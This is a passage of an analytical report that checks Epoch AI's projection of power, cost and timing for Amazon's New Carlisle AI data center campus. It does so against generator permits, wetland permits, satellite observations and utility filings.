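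## The projection to 2028 and the 2.2 gigawatt plan

Epoch AI projects that the New Carlisle campus will reach 1,925 MW of IT power on 17 March 2028, when 14 more buildings (19–32) start running just south of the existing ones. The new buildings would add 888 MW, raise the estimated capital cost of the campus to $72.9 billion, and more than double its computing capacity to 1,746,000 H100e.

Epoch takes the 2.2 gigawatt capacity from an air quality permit filed in May 2026, and bases the 2028 date on the time Amazon needed for buildings 1–16. It has much better evidence for the capacity than for the date.

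### The generators

The expansion would add 414 backup diesel generators to the campus, according to a post on X that ABC57's *The Real Story* checked with Amazon. The post gave a new total of 909, while Amazon counted 911. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station*, an entry in a database of power plants, lists 1,124.5 MW for the expansion. It also cites a post on X rather than the filing, but the two figures are consistent, since they imply about 2.7 MW per generator, close to the average at the older buildings.

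For the northern part of the campus, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025) permits 234 large generators of 2.75 MW each, nine "house" generators of 0.75 MW each and five others, totaling 654.3 MW. The nine house generators suggest nine buildings, which matches buildings 1–7, 17 and 18. Each building would then have 26 large generators, totaling 71.5 MW. Epoch's figure for the facility power of a standard building is 68 MW, roughly what 25 of those generators could supply.

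Global Energy Monitor lists almost the same total for the second site, so readers can compare backup capacity with Epoch's estimates across the whole campus. The site names are Amazon's.

| Site | Buildings | Backup capacity (MW) | Backup per building (MW) | Epoch's IT power (MW) | Backup ÷ IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBN100 | 1–7, 17–18 | 654 | 73 | 525 | 1.25 |
| SBN201 | 8–16 | 654 | 73 | 512 | 1.28 |
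| SBN210 | 19–32 | 1,125 | 80 | 888 | 1.27 |
| Total | 1–32 | 2,433 | 76 | 1,925 | 1.26 |

The ratio barely changes, so Epoch probably used the same method for the expansion as for the older buildings. Epoch's figure for total facility power is about 5% below the total backup capacity.

Epoch gives buildings 17 and 18 the same IT power as buildings 19–32, 63.5 MW each, but the 2025 permit appears to give them the same generators as buildings 1–7. Epoch may have applied the expansion's figures to two buildings that belong to the original design. If so, the first 18 buildings have about 1,024 MW instead of 1,037 MW.

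Backup capacity is only a proxy for load because backup generators almost never carry the load. Amazon told ABC57 that they run for about ten hours a year on average, mostly for tests and maintenance. A training run that saves its progress regularly can survive an outage, so an AI campus could reasonably have less backup capacity than load. A permit sets the maximum Amazon may install, and Amazon could install fewer generators or change its plans. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026), for example, came 16 months after the state issued an existing site's permit and concerns two additional generators there.

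### Comparison with the 2.2 GW plan

The projected 1,925 MW of IT power corresponds to about 2,310 MW of facility power, 5% more than the 2.2 GW plan. Epoch's figure is higher because it counts 32 buildings, while the plan has around 30.

The agreement is meaningful because the two figures probably come from different sources. The 2.2 GW figure seems to describe grid load, and Epoch's estimate relies on generators listed in a permit from almost a year later. Together they make a total demand of 2.2 to 2.3 GW fairly likely if Amazon completes the plan.

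They provide much less evidence about the 1,925 MW figure, which depends on the PUE if Epoch started from generator capacity. At Baxtel's PUE of 1.14 for the first building, a campus drawing 2,310 MW would have 2,026 MW for its computers. A campus limited to 2.2 GW would have 1,930 MW at the same PUE, almost exactly Epoch's figure. Epoch's general error range of a factor of 1.4 is far wider than any of these differences.

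### Where the 22 months come from

According to Epoch's entry for March 2028, the foundations of several buildings and a substation were visible at the site of buildings 19–32 in May 2026. Buildings 1–16 took one year and ten months to go from a similar state to running, so Epoch added the same period. The entry's exact date implies that Epoch counted from 17 May 2026.

Epoch's start date for building 16 is 23 March 2026, and 22 months before that is late May 2024. Epoch's timeline has land clearing for the southern section beginning on 10 June 2024, so the "similar state" can only describe the northern section. The 22 months therefore include all the work on buildings 8–16, from bare farmland onward. Amazon might finish 14 buildings faster on a site it has already cleared. However, the 22 months end on a date that Epoch estimated rather than observed.

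More seriously, Epoch contradicts itself about the starting point. Its entry for 3 June 2026 describes the cleared land as "still bare, with no building foundations visible yet". Foundations don't disappear in two weeks, so one of the entries must be wrong, unless they describe different parts of the site.

The June entry is more credible. Epoch has a high-resolution image from that day and none from May, so the May observation probably comes from a low-resolution image, in which graded soil could look like a foundation. A drawing from Amazon's wetland application also supports the later start. The drawing, dated 13 March 2026 and included in the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Public Notice* (2026), labels an AEP substation and a private one "to be designed by others". That leaves little time to design a substation and have it visibly under construction by May, although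 the drawing may have been out of date.

If the foundations appeared just after 3 June, Epoch's rule gives a date of early April 2028 at the earliest. Each further month without foundations delays that date by a month.

### Fourteen buildings on one day

Epoch's projection has all 14 buildings starting on the same day. This is almost certainly a simplification, because by Epoch's dating the first 18 buildings started in four groups over 16 months.

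The last of the 16 buildings was running after 22 months, but seven were running after 13 months and 11 after 19 months. If Amazon keeps the same pace, about six of the 14 new buildings would be running 13 months after the foundations appear, and about ten after 19 months. The table shows the results for different starting points, assuming that buildings 17 and 18 are running by then.

| Foundations visible | 6 new buildings (1,418 MW) | 10 new buildings (1,671 MW) | All 14 (1,925 MW) |
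|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | June 2027 | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| June 2026 | July 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 |
| September 2026 | October 2027 | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| December 2026 | January 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Epoch's single step therefore probably understates the campus's power in late 2027 and overstates it in spring 2028. Global Energy Monitor gives 2027 as the planned start of the expansion, which fits a first group of buildings starting that year. But it gives 2026 for the northern site, where half a million chips were already running in 2025, so its dates are only approximate.

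In its table of past and future records, Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle will take first place by IT power on 17 March 2028 and lose it to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin on 13 May. If New Carlisle is delayed by two months and Fairwater isn't, New Carlisle will never regain the lead.

### The wetland permits

Local disputes over the campus affect the schedule mainly through two permits for filling wetlands and streams at SBN210. One is a federal permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers and the other is a state water quality certificate. The Hoosier Environmental Council, which opposes both, wrote in *Amazon's Data Center on Grand Kankakee Marsh* (2026) that completing SBN210 "hinges on the approval" of the two permits.

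Amazon first applied for the state certificate in January 2025 and changed the project after a public hearing that April. In 2025 it also graded 0.93 acres of wetland by mistake. The state then stopped work in or near the affected wetlands, according to Construction Owners' *IDEM Halts Amazon Data Center Work Over Wetlands Violation*. The state published the revised application on 13 May 2026, the same month Epoch reported foundations. Residents still urged the state to refuse it at a July hearing, according to ABC57's *Public voices concerns as Amazon seeks permit to impact wetlands*. HEC was still campaigning against both permits in August.

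The revised plan would permanently fill 4.94 acres of wetland and preserve 4.82 acres. The main wetland is about 9.7 acres, so it is almost certainly the 10-acre wetland that Weise and Metz say would help determine the number of buildings. If the plan were refused, Amazon would probably have to redesign the site or drop some of the 14 buildings, but it could still build those on dry ground.

State approval is likely. In June 2026, Indiana granted a similar certificate for a data center in Fort Wayne despite local objections, according to HEC's *Despite Opposition, IDEM Issues Water Quality Certificate for Project Zodiac Data Center* (2026). The federal permit is harder to predict. HEC's legal director, David Van Gilder, said that denial is a real possibility in the federal process, according to Gerber's *Five Indiana data centers avoided federal water permits* (2026).

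In March 2026 Amazon asked the county for another year of groundwater pumping at the southwest corner of the site, at up to 35 million gallons a day, so that crews could keep working (95.3 MNC, *Residents voice concerns over Amazon dewatering request*, 2026). If the pumping is for buildings 19–32, Amazon expected to be working below ground until about spring 2027. That would be consistent with crews laying foundations over many months and finishing well after May 2026.

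### What Trainium3 changes

Epoch assumes that buildings 19–32 will hold Trainium3 chips. This assumption affects the estimate of computing capacity but not the power estimate, which is based on the generators. At Epoch's ratio for Trainium3, the 888 MW would power roughly 730,000 chips, which would provide about 928,000 H100e. With Trainium2, it would provide about 670,000 H100e, and the full campus would have 1.49 million instead of 1.75 million. Amazon may also have a newer chip to install by 2028.

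The change of chip could have a larger effect on the date. The 22-month figure is based on a type of building that Amazon cools with outside air and had built many times. Trainium3 servers may need liquid cooling, and the expansion's larger backup capacity per building also suggests a different design.

The schedule for Buildings 17 and 18, the first for which Epoch assumes Trainium3, is a reason to expect delays at the later buildings. If the two start operating in the first half of 2027, as AWS reportedly expects, they will have taken at least seven months from finished roofs, and perhaps more than a year, compared with Epoch's default of five months. Other factors may have delayed them, but given the later foundations and the open permits, the last of the 14 buildings looks more likely to start in the second half of 2028 than in March.

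### The power supply

Satellite images can show a substation, but not how much electricity a utility has agreed to deliver through it or when. Amazon told ABC57 that both New Carlisle campuses get their power from the regional grid, so AEP's subsidiary Indiana Michigan Power has to supply nearly all of it. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* describes the site as powered by natural gas, which may refer to power plants elsewhere on the grid.

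AEP's October 2024 proposal to the grid operator PJM covered 1,100 MW and named sites 100 and 201. Those names match the first two sites in the permits, and the two sites now have 18 buildings. Epoch estimates that the 18 buildings need 1,244 MW of facility power, 13% more than the proposal covered. Amazon may have asked for more since then, or the buildings may need less than Epoch thinks. A PUE of 1.06 would lower the estimate to 1,100 MW, but that is very low for a peak PUE.

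SBN210 was not part of that proposal and needs about the same amount of power. Subtracting 1,100 MW from the 2.2 GW plan leaves 1,100 MW for the expansion, close to Epoch's 1,066 MW of facility power and the 1,125 MW of generators. AEP allowed about 26 months between presenting the two stations for the first sites and the start of service in December 2026. On the same schedule, AEP would have had to propose a station for SBN210 by January 2026 for the power to arrive by March 2028.

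That schedule isn't a hard limit, because half a million chips were running in Indiana 14 months before the service date in the proposal. AEP must have supplied hundreds of megawatts earlier or by another route. But Epoch counts 1,092 MW as running in March 2026, nine months before that date, and it can't tell from its images whether the grid could deliver all of that in March or whether some finished buildings had to wait for power.

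Amazon has faced this problem elsewhere. Rives and Bennett (2026) reported that AWS and the utility Duke Energy had both applied to run diesel generators at a new 21-building Amazon campus in North Carolina. Duke probably applied because it doesn't expect the grid connection to be ready in time.

AEP's load forecast also suggests a slow increase. It spreads Indiana's growth, about half of it from Amazon's campus, over the years to around 2030. The forecast includes other customers and gives no separate schedule for New Carlisle, but its end date is consistent with the campus reaching full load a year or two after Epoch's date for the last building.

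### Capacity and consumption

Even when finished and with a full grid connection, the campus would use less than 2.3 GW on average. At the 60–80% of capacity that Epoch AI considers typical, it would use about 1.4 to 1.85 GW, or 12 to 16 terawatt-hours a year. Running at 2.2 GW all year would use 19 terawatt-hours, so Weise and Metz's phrase "will consume 2.2 gigawatts" is best read as a maximum.

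San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI, so the finished campus would use roughly twice as much electricity as the city. Comparing the campus's capacity with San Diego's average would overstate the ratio at almost three to one. AEP still has to plan for the campus's maximum demand, because a single training run could keep most of the campus busy at once.
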